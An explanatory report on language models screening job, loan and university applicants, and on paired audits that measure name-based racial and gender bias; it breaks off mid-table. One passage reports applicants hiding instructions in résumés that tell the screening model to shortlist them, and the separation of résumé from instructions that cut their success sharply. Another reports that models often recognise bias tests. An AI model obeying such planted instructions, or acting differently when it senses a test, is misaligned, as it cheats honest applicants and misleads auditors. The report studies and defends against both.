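# Language models in hiring, lending and admissions decisions

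## How are language models used to judge applicants, and what would count as discrimination?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from a vast body of text to produce text in reply to an instruction. Employers, lenders and universities use these models to process applications. A model can extract facts from a résumé, score it against a job posting, rank applicants, or write a summary for the person who decides. In many countries, the law forbids basing decisions about jobs, mortgages or university places on traits such as race or sex. Finding out whether language models rely on these traits anyway requires testing, and the answer depends partly on where in the process the model is used.

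### One job application, step by step

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) sets out a general design for a résumé-screening system and tests four language models using 14 job postings. One posting is for a backend software engineer, who builds the parts of a website that visitors do not see. It requires experience in backend work and three skills, including SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

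A résumé goes into an applicant tracking system, the database employers use to collect applications and move them from stage to stage. Software extracts the text and sorts it into fields such as employers, dates, degrees and skills. A language model handles unusual layouts and odd job titles better than older software, but it can also drop a line or make one up, and the mistake carries over into every later step. Some applicants hide instructions in their résumés telling the model to shortlist them. Roy and colleagues cut the success rate of such instructions from about 96% to below 6% by separating the résumé from the system's own instructions and specifying who may change a decision.

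Next the system compares the applicant's profile with the posting. A keyword program gives no credit for SQL to someone who never writes the word, but a language model can treat a line about querying a company's sales database as evidence of the skill. Accepting such evidence is ordinary screening, but employers want someone with the proper authority to decide whether to waive a requirement.

The comparison has to end in some form of judgement, and the employer chooses which. Roy and colleagues tried six:

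- shortlist or reject
- a grade from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a checklist that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear
- a choice between two résumés
- a ranking of four

The scores mean different things for different models. The cut-off that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer with a pass mark of 60 who switched from one model to the other would change which applicants passed, even if the job requirements stayed the same.

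The system may then summarize the applicant or give reasons for the score, and a busy recruiter may read that instead of the résumé. Roy and colleagues found that the stated reasons often did not match the decision they were supposed to explain.

Finally, a person decides whom to interview. In *AI Adoption Research*, a UK government survey, 84% of businesses using AI reported at least some human input or checking. That figure covers all uses of AI, not just hiring, and doesn't measure how much checking they do. If a recruiter opens only the top 20 of 400 ranked applications, the other 380 applicants are rejected on their ranking alone.

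### Loan files and university applications

A loan file holds more figures and less prose. For *MortarBench* (2026), Toles, Lu and colleagues built synthetic American mortgage files, each with 60 days of bank transactions and the industry's standard form, on which borrowers list their jobs, assets and debts. They drew their questions, such as whether the payroll deposits match the employers on the form, from those loan officers had asked a working chatbot. In this role, the language model supplies facts, and a loan officer still makes the credit decision.

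A language model can introduce bias when it extracts facts about applicants, even if it doesn't score or rank them. Toles and colleagues inserted payments from senders with different names into the bank statements and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models flagged 15.7% of payments from senders with English names and 74.0% of those from senders with non-English names, although the descriptions were otherwise the same. A loan officer might then question one applicant's deposits but not another's because of the senders' names.

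University applications combine records with personal writing. In the College Board's *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions*, which draws on a survey sent to about 2,800 institutions in July 2025, 97% of colleges required transcripts. In holistic review, where staff weigh the whole file together, nearly all gave at least some importance to school grades (98%) and course difficulty (94%). Some colleges also admit by formula, which leaves less for a language model to interpret. Essays leave the most to interpret because they are long and applicants often use them to write about their family, faith or background. A model that scores essays therefore receives a good deal of personal information that grades don't contain.

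### What changed from older scoring models

Lenders scored applicants by computer long before language models existed. A conventional credit-scoring model starts from records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and missed payments, and whether they repaid. A statistical procedure finds how much weight to give each input to best predict repayment, and the model then uses a new applicant's figures to calculate a probability of default. The lender can list every input, remove one, and later compare the predictions with what borrowers did. The model can still be unfair, because it reproduces any bias in the records. The records are also incomplete, since a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

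A general-purpose language model has usually had no such training. Its developers trained it to predict text, without using repayment histories or staff appraisals to link a score of 70 to an outcome. It takes in whatever the applicant wrote, so nobody can list its inputs in advance. The wording of the instruction can change the result. The two kinds of model can also be used together, with a language model extracting facts from documents and a conventional model scoring the applicant.

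A language model can learn to favour or disfavour a group from the books and web pages it is trained on. In that text, some names appear more often near "nurse" and others near "engineer", and many writers express prejudice outright. Picking up these patterns helps the model predict the text. Developers then train the model further by having people compare pairs of answers and making the preferred sort of answer more likely. If those people mark down answers that are disrespectful to women or minorities, the old pattern may weaken. It may also survive in tasks that nobody rated, or the correction may go too far, so that the model favours the groups it once disfavoured. Knowing how developers trained a model is not enough to tell which of these happened.

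### How many organisations use these tools

Published figures for employers run from under a fifth to nearly nine in ten, largely because the surveys put different questions to different people.

The Census Bureau has the broadest official data for the United States. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 study of its business survey, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The share was 32% when weighted by employment, because larger firms use AI more. By 3 May 2026, the Bureau's figure for all firms was 19.8%, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

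SHRM, the American professional body for human resources staff, asked more directly about hiring in a December 2025 survey of HR professionals, published in *The State of AI in HR 2026*. The report's main text gives the sample size as 1,908, but its methodology gives 1,722. Of those surveyed, 39% worked in organisations whose HR function used AI, and 27% reported AI use in recruiting. Common uses included parsing résumés and scheduling interviews, and some organisations used AI to match candidates to jobs. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI somewhere in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100.

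Companies that sell résumé services publish much higher numbers. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions, based on a March 2026 poll of 1,000 American HR employees. Resume Genius surveyed 1,500 hiring managers and members of hiring teams, and reported that 87% of hiring managers use AI in at least one part of recruitment, most commonly for screening résumés (58%). Neither result can hold for American employers in general if only about a fifth of firms use AI at all. The results may be more accurate for individual recruiters at large companies, where drafting a job advertisement with a chatbot could count as using AI. SHRM's 27% is a better guide to organisations with HR staff, but it includes AI of every kind, even software without a language model.

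Finance has better surveys, though they also rarely isolate language models in lending. Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* that 54% of the financial firms they surveyed were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling. That figure does not separate conventional machine learning from generative AI, the family that includes language models. For any purpose, 75% of firms used conventional machine learning and 71% used generative AI. About two-thirds of the firms did not monitor their AI for bias.

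The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of 196 financial firms on 26 October 2026. As DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported, 86% used AI, and 56% of their AI systems were generative. Among the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, but only 2% had given them broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within the next year, for sensitive steps such as approving outcomes for customers, so few firms would let an agent approve a loan by itself.

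Reporters have named universities that use AI in admissions but have not counted them. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) describes admissions offices across the United States turning to AI to help read essays and review transcripts, with Virginia Tech and the California Institute of Technology as examples. Fortune (2025) reported on an essay reader that can scan about 250,000 essays in under an hour. Human readers average two minutes per essay, so they would need more than 8,000 hours. Fortune also reported that Georgia Tech uses a tool for a simpler task, entering transfer students' courses into a database, which staff used to do by hand. Acuity Insights, a company that sells admissions assessments, surveyed 160 admissions leaders in four countries. EdScoop reported that just over half believed AI would transform the evaluation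 of applicants, but this doesn't show how many use it now.

### What counts as discrimination

A *protected characteristic* is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, that the law forbids decision-makers to base a decision on. An employer who rejects a 58-year-old because of their age has based the decision on a protected characteristic. Which traits are protected depends on the country and the kind of decision.

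A *proxy* is a permitted piece of information that reveals or stands in for a protected characteristic. In a city with segregated neighbourhoods, a postcode allows a fair guess at an applicant's race. Deleting the name and date of birth from a résumé may not hide the applicant's age, because the year of graduation still indicates it approximately.

*Disparate treatment* means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. A system does this if it gives a résumé 80 points under a man's name and 70 under a woman's, with every other word the same.

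*Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group more than another and the organization using it cannot adequately justify it. Suppose an employer sets its system to reject everyone who has spent more than a year out of work. The rule applies to everyone, but it will exclude more women than men wherever mothers are more likely than fathers to stay at home with small children. This is disparate impact unless the employer has a good job-related reason for the rule. European lawyers call it indirect discrimination, and legal systems differ on what counts as a good enough reason.

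### Three meanings of equality

"Fair" has at least three meanings, and a system can be fair in one sense but not another. Under equal treatment, identical applicants get identical results. Researchers test for this with a *paired audit*, in which a model judges applications that are the same except for a cue to a protected characteristic, usually the name. Under equal selection rates, the same share of each group's applicants succeeds. The difference between two groups' rates, in percentage points, is the *gap*. Under equal accuracy, the system makes mistakes about each group equally often. For example, it rejects qualified women as often as qualified men.

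Say 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women meet its requirements, perhaps because fewer women hold a certificate that the job demands. A system that ignores sex and never errs selects those 60 men and 40 women. It treats identical applicants alike and is equally accurate for both groups, but its selection rate is 20 percentage points higher for men. The employer could close the gap by selecting 50 of each. It would then reject 10 qualified men and accept 10 unqualified women, and a man and a woman with the same file could get different decisions.

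Equal selection rates can also hide a bad system. Now suppose that 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women are qualified, and that the system relies heavily on an unbroken work record, which predicts ability less well for the women. It selects 50 men, 45 of them qualified, and 50 women, 30 of them qualified. The selection rates are equal, and changing the name on a résumé makes no difference, but the system has rejected 20 qualified women and only 5 qualified men.

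Equal accuracy can also mean different things. In the earlier example, with 60 qualified men and 40 qualified women, a system might select 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in each group. It would pick 48 qualified and 8 unqualified men, and 32 qualified and 12 unqualified women. Qualified men and women would have the same chance of selection, but 86% of the selected men would be qualified, compared with 73% of the selected women. A manager who saw only the shortlist might conclude that the system was too lenient with women. Whatever software is used, this gap appears when a larger share of the men is qualified and the system selects qualified applicants at the same rate in both groups, and unqualified applicants at the same rate in both groups. Selecting 12 unqualified men and 8 unqualified women instead would make both shortlists 80% qualified, but an unqualified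 man would then have a 30% chance of selection and an unqualified woman only 13%.

All these calculations require knowing which applicants are qualified, but employers and lenders seldom find out how rejected applicants would have done. A paired audit doesn't require this knowledge, only two versions of the same application.

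## How do researchers test a model for bias against applicants?

Social scientists developed the paired audit before language models existed, to test human employers. They sent out fictitious applications and counted the replies. Audits of models use most of the same design and share some of its weaknesses.

### Experiments on human employers

Ordinary employment records can't show whether employers discriminate, because employers see things about applicants that researchers don't. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided this problem by inventing the applicants. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. They usually sent each employer four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé had a distinctively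 White name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other had a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington. They assigned the names at random, so the two groups had the same qualifications on average.

Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with African-American names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. For 83% of the advertisements, the employer called nobody, and for another 5% it called equal numbers from each group. The gap came from the remaining 12%, where employers favoured White names more than twice as often as African-American ones.

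Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They sent about 83,600 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies, usually four pairs per job, with one Black and one White name in each pair. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

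Companies varied widely around that average. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was almost exactly zero, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An audit of a model can miss bias in the same way if it averages over jobs where the model favours different groups.

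### The same design with a model as the employer

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, rebuilt this experiment for 14 language models. (They give Kline and colleagues' gap as 1.6 points, but the figure in the original article is 2.1.) For each of 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs, they wrote four pairs of candidates, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. The researchers instructed each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should go on to a phone interview.

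The researchers submitted each candidate to the model in a separate request. Field experimenters can't send an employer the same résumé twice under different names without arousing suspicion, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to vary the wording, fonts and layout. The model has no record of the first request when it receives the second, so the two applications can be identical except for the name.

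Researchers can work out the gap, here the first group's rate of "yes" answers minus the second group's, from the pairs. In each pair, either both applicants advance, or neither does, or only one does. Pairs in which both advance add one to each group's total, so they cancel out in the subtraction. Call the number of pairs in which only the first group's applicant advances *b*, the number in which only the second group's does *c*, and the total number of pairs *n*. Then:

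gap = 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *n*

Suppose a researcher tests a model on 10,000 pairs of applicants, one from each of two groups. In 300 pairs only the first group's applicant advances, and in 240 only the second group's does. The first group's rate of advancing is therefore 0.6 percentage points higher.

### Could the gap be chance?

If the name makes no difference, a pair that splits is as likely to split one way as the other, like a coin toss. Here there were 540 tosses, so about 270 should have gone each way. McNemar's test measures how surprising the actual result is:

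(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (|300 − 240| − 1)² / 540 ≈ 6.4

When only chance is at work, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about one time in 20 and 6.63 about one time in 100. The invented result therefore passes the usual 5% threshold but just misses the 1% threshold.

The formula leaves out the 9,460 pairs that did not split, because a pair in which both applicants advance, or neither does, favours neither applicant. Those pairs affect only the size of the gap. If the same 540 splits had come from 1,000 pairs, the gap would be 6 points but the statistic would still be 6.4. If instead 3,030 of the 10,000 pairs had split one way and 2,970 the other, the gap would still be 0.6 points, but the statistic would fall to about 0.6, because a difference of 60 between heads and tails in 6,000 coin tosses could easily arise by chance.

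Two applications that differ only in the applicant's name can get different results even when the name has no effect, because most models choose their words partly at random. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) sent models the same application under the same name more than once. Anthropic's Haiku gave the same score on 35% of the repeated requests, and a small Llama model did so on 97% with its temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. A difference within a single pair is therefore weak evidence of bias, and researchers need repeated runs to measure how much a model's scores vary when the application and name stay the same.

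Researchers also have to use the same number of scores when they compare differences between groups with random variation between runs. An early draft by Morla and colleagues divided the spread between the highest and lowest of six scores, one for each combination of race and sex, by the difference between two repeated runs. The ratio was about 2.4, which looked like substantial bias. But if the randomness follows a bell curve, the spread of six random draws is on average about 2.25 times the spread of two, so nearly all of the apparent bias came from comparing six scores with two.

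Researchers routinely make two further corrections. Gao and colleagues wrote four pairs for each posting, and those pairs aren't independent evidence because they share the posting's peculiarities, so the team recalculated the uncertainty by resampling whole postings. They also tested 14 models, and running more tests makes it more likely that one will pass the 5% threshold by luck, so they used a stricter threshold of about 0.36% for each model. The invented result above would fail the stricter test, because chance would produce it about 1.1% of the time.

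### What a name tells the model

Most audits signal race and sex by name alone. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) surveyed nearly 7,900 Americans and found that names vary in how strongly they signal race. People were less likely to identify Jalen and Nia as Black names than DaShawn and Tanisha. Highly educated Black mothers more often choose Jalen and Nia, so an audit's result may depend on which names the researcher picks.

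People also infer class from names. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected about 152,000 judgements of 1,000 names from 11,530 people. On average, respondents thought that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with White names. Even when a description gave the person's degree, respondents placed those with Black names in a lower social class, though the difference was much smaller for Ivy League graduates. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers about the names in their audit. The volunteers judged the Black names to be lower-status in 56% of ratings and the White names in none, and they assumed that 95% of Hispanic names belonged to people born abroad.

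A decision that changes when only the applicant's name changes is unacceptable, because the qualifications are the same. But the test doesn't show why the name mattered. A model that gives an applicant a lower score when she is named Lakisha may be responding to race, to presumed poverty, or to how rare the name is. Kline and colleagues looked for such effects among human employers by comparing first names within each combination of race and sex. They found no significant differences, but models may behave differently. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, published a database with ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and of 26 other traits for 336, which researchers can use to check what a name suggests before using it in a test.

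### Scores, yes-or-no decisions and rankings

When researchers ask a model for a yes-or-no decision, they can detect a difference in treatment only if it moves a candidate across the model's cut-off. If a name lowers a candidate's score from 82 to 79 and the cut-off is 70, the candidate advances under both names. Very strong and very weak candidates therefore seldom get different decisions under different names, and an audit that used only such candidates would find little even in a biased model. Morla and colleagues therefore made borderline cases the largest group of their applications. Researchers can detect smaller differences by asking for scores, but a difference of three points may never change who gets an interview.

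Ranking resembles a recruiter's task, but it requires showing the model several candidates together, in some order. Language models tend to choose an option partly because of its place in a list, a tendency that *One Bias After Another* (2026) and earlier work call position bias. Labels can have a similar effect. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a résumé-ranking system that did best when the right candidate came first, mainly because it favored the label "A", which the first candidate carried. In an audit that always listed the White applicant first, either effect would look like racial bias, so careful auditors put each group in every position equally often.

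Researchers must also decide whether to allow ties. A model forced to rank four identical applications without ties can only do so arbitrarily, and the order in which they are presented will influence the ranking. If researchers allow ties, the model can rank all four equally, but then they learn nothing about its preferences.

### Does the format change the verdict?

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (July 2026) suggested that these choices explain why earlier audits disagreed about which groups models favour. Lukk gave 14 models invented requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated requests one at a time on a scale of 1 to 5, those with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with White names. When the same models ranked requests side by side, those with Asian names placed 0.067 positions lower than those with White names, while those with Black names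 did neither better nor worse. The effects were small, but their direction depended on whether the models rated or ranked the requests.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested in September whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding how urgently patients need care). They sent 40,726 requests to three proprietary models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two that anyone can download (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3). They took 12 applications for each domain from Morla and colleagues and submitted each one under 40 names, five for every combination of sex and four racial groups. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed.

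In some sets, all four applications were the same except for the name, which makes the purpose of the test easy to guess. Other sets disguised the purpose by using four applications of different quality. Across the disguised sets, each racial group appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position, so any consistent difference between groups had to come from the names.

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 tests, one for each combination of three domains, three formats and four comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women's names with men's). At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two positive results, so they corrected for multiple tests. After the correction, none of the 36 comparisons was statistically significant. The main test, which they had specified in advance, also did not find that the treatment of Black applicants in hiring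 reversed between rating and ranking.

The individual hiring results were small:

- Ratings were 0.047 points higher for Black names than for White names, with a 95% interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.002 to 0.092.
- Models shortlisted 56% of applicants, with a gap of 0.2 points in favour of White names. The interval ran from 0.5 points in their favour to 0.2 points against them.
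- In disguised rankings, Black names came 0.03 of a position ahead of White names, but the interval stretched from 0.15 behind to 0.20 ahead.

The rating result is in the same direction as Lukk's and about half as large. Lending ratings also favoured Black names, by 0.045 points. Taken alone, each of these two results has an interval that excludes zero, so ratings could still slightly favour Black names, as Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge.

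Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 of a position, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or sex. The estimates are too uncertain to say that the position effect is larger, but an employer can easily remove it by shuffling the list or by running the ranking several times in different orders.

Vohra and Ravikiran's study also shows how an audit can create the appearance of bias. They reran part of the hiring test with rephrased instructions to see whether wording mattered, and Black names scored 0.32 points lower under one version. This happened because the schedule that assigned names to applications was flawed and had given Black names weaker applications on average. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

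### Models often recognise a test

Lukk told models to divide $10,000 among several requests that were identical except for the name, and the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also differed in content, equal splits almost disappeared, and the average difference between the sums given to White and other names rose from $36 to $121. The models may have split the money equally in the first test because they recognised a test for bias, or because the prompts resembled examples from their training. They may also have done so simply because the requests were identical, in which case equal sums were the right answer.

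Vohra and Ravikiran tried to separate these explanations. Their models ranked all the applicants equal in every set of four applications that differed only by name, and also when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties were not a special response to race. In a new session, the researchers showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for. In their own words, the models described 89% of both the name-only sets and the hobby or neighbourhood sets as tests of fairness or bias. Because sets of otherwise identical applications also looked like tests, the experiment can't show whether the ties resulted from the matching applications or from their resemblance to a test.

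Whether models say they recognize a bias test also depends on how researchers ask. When the question offered "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as one of several choices, models picked it for 70% of the disguised sets, but also for 74% of comparable sets in which all the names came from the same group and there was no bias to find. When the question didn't suggest that answer, they described only 2% of the disguised sets as bias tests, and none of the applications they had seen one at a time. On this evidence, it is safer to show applications one at a time, as Gao and colleagues did, or to vary their content.

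### Finding no effect and excluding one

A test can find no effect because there is none or because the test is too imprecise to detect one. In the first hiring rankings, the estimate was close to zero, but its interval was wide enough to include a penalty of 0.067 of a position, the size Lukk had reported for Asian names. To exclude such a penalty, researchers use an equivalence test, in which they choose a margin in advance and check whether the data are inconsistent with any effect at least as large as the margin.

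Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin for rankings at 0.067 and added 600 sets of hiring applications to the original 150. Across all 750 sets, the difference between Black and White names was 0.008 of a position, and the test excluded any difference larger than 0.052 in either direction. They decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result, so this is somewhat weaker evidence than a test planned from the start. The test also compares Black names with White ones, whereas Lukk's penalty fell on Asian names.

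The study did not extend its lending test in this way. Its ranking tests could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 of a position in lending and 0.232 in triage, so they would probably have missed a penalty of 0.067 in either domain. The evidence from ratings is better, because Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out an advantage as large as Lukk's 0.09 points in all three domains.

Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings to see whether their method would detect them. It measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but was unreliable at 0.10 and 0.05, which are closer to the sizes in dispute. They also ran Lukk's original requests through their five models and got effects in the same direction as Lukk's, though neither was distinguishable from zero. The reversal may therefore depend on something in the charity requests,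 or on whether models are forced to choose, since Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties and the earlier ranking audits did not. They also switched reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it, and employers may well leave it on.

### What a paired audit cannot show

The gap found in a paired audit can differ from the gap an employer would see among its own applicants, because it can depend on how many of the applications are borderline. Morla and colleagues designed their applications to be clear or borderline, and warn against reading any of their rates as a rate in a real population. Suppose a model treats names differently only for borderline candidates, with a gap of 4 points among them. If half of an audit's applications are borderline, the overall gap in the audit would be 2 points. At a company where one applicant in ten is borderline, it would be 0.4 points. The impact ratios used in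 US discrimination law also depend on who applies.

A paired audit can't detect disparate impact from a neutral-looking rule, such as rejecting everyone who has spent more than a year out of work, because both applications in a pair have the same work history and the rule treats them identically.

The result holds only for the cues the researchers varied. According to Gaddis, only 18.9% of Black children born in New York State between 1994 and 2012 had a distinctively Black first name, so a test built on such names leaves out most Black applicants. A college, a church or a turn of phrase may reveal their race instead. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares four ways of conveying who a chatbot's user is: a first name, a dialect, earlier conversation and an explicit label such as "Black male". The conclusions about bias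 were inconsistent across cues. A model that passes a test with names could still fail one with dialect, which matters most where applicants write at length, as in admissions essays.

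## Do language models favour some groups when they screen résumés?

Some audits published since 2024 have found that language models favour White applicants, while others have found that they favour Black applicants, men, women or no group at all. Most of the gaps are at most a few percentage points. Chat models have favoured women more often than men. The findings on race conflict more than those on gender, even between two audits of the same model in the same year.

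### Early tests of GPT

Bloomberg's *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems* describes a 2024 test of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each of four jobs, reporters had GPT-4 write eight nearly identical résumés. They gave each résumé a name typical of a different group (men and women with Asian, Black, Hispanic or White names), shuffled the order and asked the model to rank all eight. For a financial analyst job, names typical of Asian women came first more than twice as often as names typical of Black men. For a human resources job, the model tended to rank women's names higher. No group was at a disadvantage in all four jobs.

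In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, Lerner objected that the reporters had not checked whether chance could explain the differences. Lerner's company, interviewing.io, sells interview practice to engineers. In 1,000 rankings of eight résumés, an unbiased model would put each group first about 125 times, but any count from about 105 to 145 would be consistent with chance. Lerner found that GPT-3.5's choices differed from chance for financial analysts and HR specialists, but not for software engineers or retail managers. GPT-4's choices did not differ significantly from chance for any of the four jobs.

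Two of GPT-3.5's four results were significant, so Lerner went too far in concluding that the data held no evidence of racial bias, although the HR result may reflect sex more than race. The two analyses also differ on software engineers. Bloomberg reported that Black women's names came first 11% of the time, 36% less often than the best-placed group's. This implies a rate of about 17% for the best-placed group, which chance would rarely produce in 1,000 rankings.

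In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to score résumés instead of ranking them. They used one résumé for each of ten occupations and made 32 versions of it, each with a different name. The model scored every version 50 times under each of three prompts, giving 48,000 scores in all. When the prompt asked for a rating from 1 to 100, White names scored 1.14 points higher than Asian names, 0.91 higher than Black names and 0.75 higher than Hispanic names. The other two prompts asked how likely the model was to interview or hire the applicant, and on these the average differences between racial groups were not significant. Women scored 0.28 points lower than men on the interview question, a difference just short of significance.

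Armstrong and colleagues found larger differences when they gave GPT-3.5 only a name and asked it to write the résumé. The women's résumés had about 16 months less work experience than the men's. Of 80 résumés written for Asian names, 15 listed work or study in Asia, although the prompt said the applicant was looking for a job in the United States. The model associated names with different careers, but those associations had little effect on its scores when it judged a complete résumé.

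### A search model as the screener

The most widely quoted figures on racial bias come from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), which tested three systems of a different kind, called embedding models. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An employer can use one to search a large pool of résumés, with software picking out those whose numbers are closest to the job description's. The model never produces a written answer or explanation.

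Wilson and Caliskan used 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They put a first name and the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans, at the top of each résumé. For each model and occupation, they selected the 10% of résumés closest to the job descriptions and tested whether one group was overrepresented. White names had a significant advantage in about 85% of the tests comparing race, and Black names in about 9%. In the tests comparing gender, men's names had an advantage in 52% and women's in 11%.

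These percentages count how often a difference was significant, not its size. They also depend on how common the names are. In the main test, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of online text, because White Americans outnumber Black Americans by about that much. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were as rare as the Black ones, Black names were favoured in 52% of tests and White names in 22%.

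The models were therefore responding at least partly to how familiar a name was. This can still hurt Black applicants if their names are rarer, and employers would be wrong to ignore it. But the main test probably exaggerates the problem, since a larger population can have more distinct names, not just more people with each name. The 85% figure doesn't show that the models would prefer a White name to an equally common Black one.

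### Real applications from teachers

For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, also from 2024, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained applications for teaching jobs from a large Texas school district through a public records request. They used 801 that included a résumé and a recorded interview, which they transcribed. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of sex and four racial groups, by changing the name, the pronouns and other obvious clues. Eight models then summarized each candidate and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

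The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates higher than White candidates, though these differences were smaller for the two models from the French company Mistral. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), extended the work to eleven models. According to its *Supplemental Material*, the rating differences led to gaps of a few percentage points in the share of candidates hired, and the gaps were largest when only candidates with the top rating were hired.

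Gaebler and colleagues tested whether the models favoured minority candidates because the district was racially diverse. They replaced its name with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia and got similar results from GPT-3.5. The pattern also held when they reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or dropped the request for a summary.

This contradicts Armstrong and colleagues, who used a version of GPT-3.5 released less than three months earlier and found that it slightly favoured White names. The written summary can't explain the difference, because Gaebler and colleagues got the same pattern without one. The choice of jobs might explain it, because Gaebler and colleagues tested only teaching, while Armstrong and colleagues averaged over ten occupations. Armstrong and colleagues' racial gap was also small and appeared under only one of their three prompts, so their result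 is less secure.

### Higher scores for women, lower ones for Black men

An, Huang and colleagues (2025), whose experiment VoxDev describes, looked at race and sex together. They generated about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and with names that signalled both. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3-70b scored the résumés from 0 to 100. Women scored higher than men with comparable qualifications, while Black men scored lower. For GPT, these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one or two percentage points, depending on the employer's cut-off.

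Wilson and Caliskan had found a similar pattern in embedding models. When they compared men with White names and men with Black names, the White names had the advantage in every test. Black women's names beat Black men's in 67% of tests and lost in 15%. Between White men and White women, neither sex had a consistent advantage. (All of these tests used the more common White names.)

An audit that combines men and women can miss racial gaps that run in opposite directions. Suppose a model selects White men 2 percentage points more often than Black men, and Black women 2 percentage points more often than White women. If each racial group has equal numbers of men and women, the overall racial gap would be zero.

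A model can also favour women on one question and men on another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-4 and three Llama 2 models, on 120 real résumés. The résumés appeared under men's and women's names, or under neutral names followed by pronouns. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as better qualified. But when asked what salary to offer, all except GPT-4 and Gemini suggested less for women. The pay gap was small, less than 3 cents on the dollar across all industries. The researchers asked each question separately, so the models' hiring answers could not have affected their salary answers.

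### Fourteen models, one prompt

The yes-or-no audit by Gao and colleagues (June 2026) is the broadest comparison of models. All 14 models judged the same 24,024 pairs of applicants with White and Black names. For 13 of them, the researchers also compared 48,048 pairs that differed in sex. The prompt gave the company, job title, location and posting date, followed by the applicant's profile.

In the table, a positive gap favours White applicants or men, and a negative gap favours Black applicants or women. An asterisk marks gaps that remain significant after correction for testing many models. The table dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2025, when Anthropic released it, rather than October 2024, the date Gao and colleagues give.

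| Model | Released | "Yes" answers in race test | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53* |
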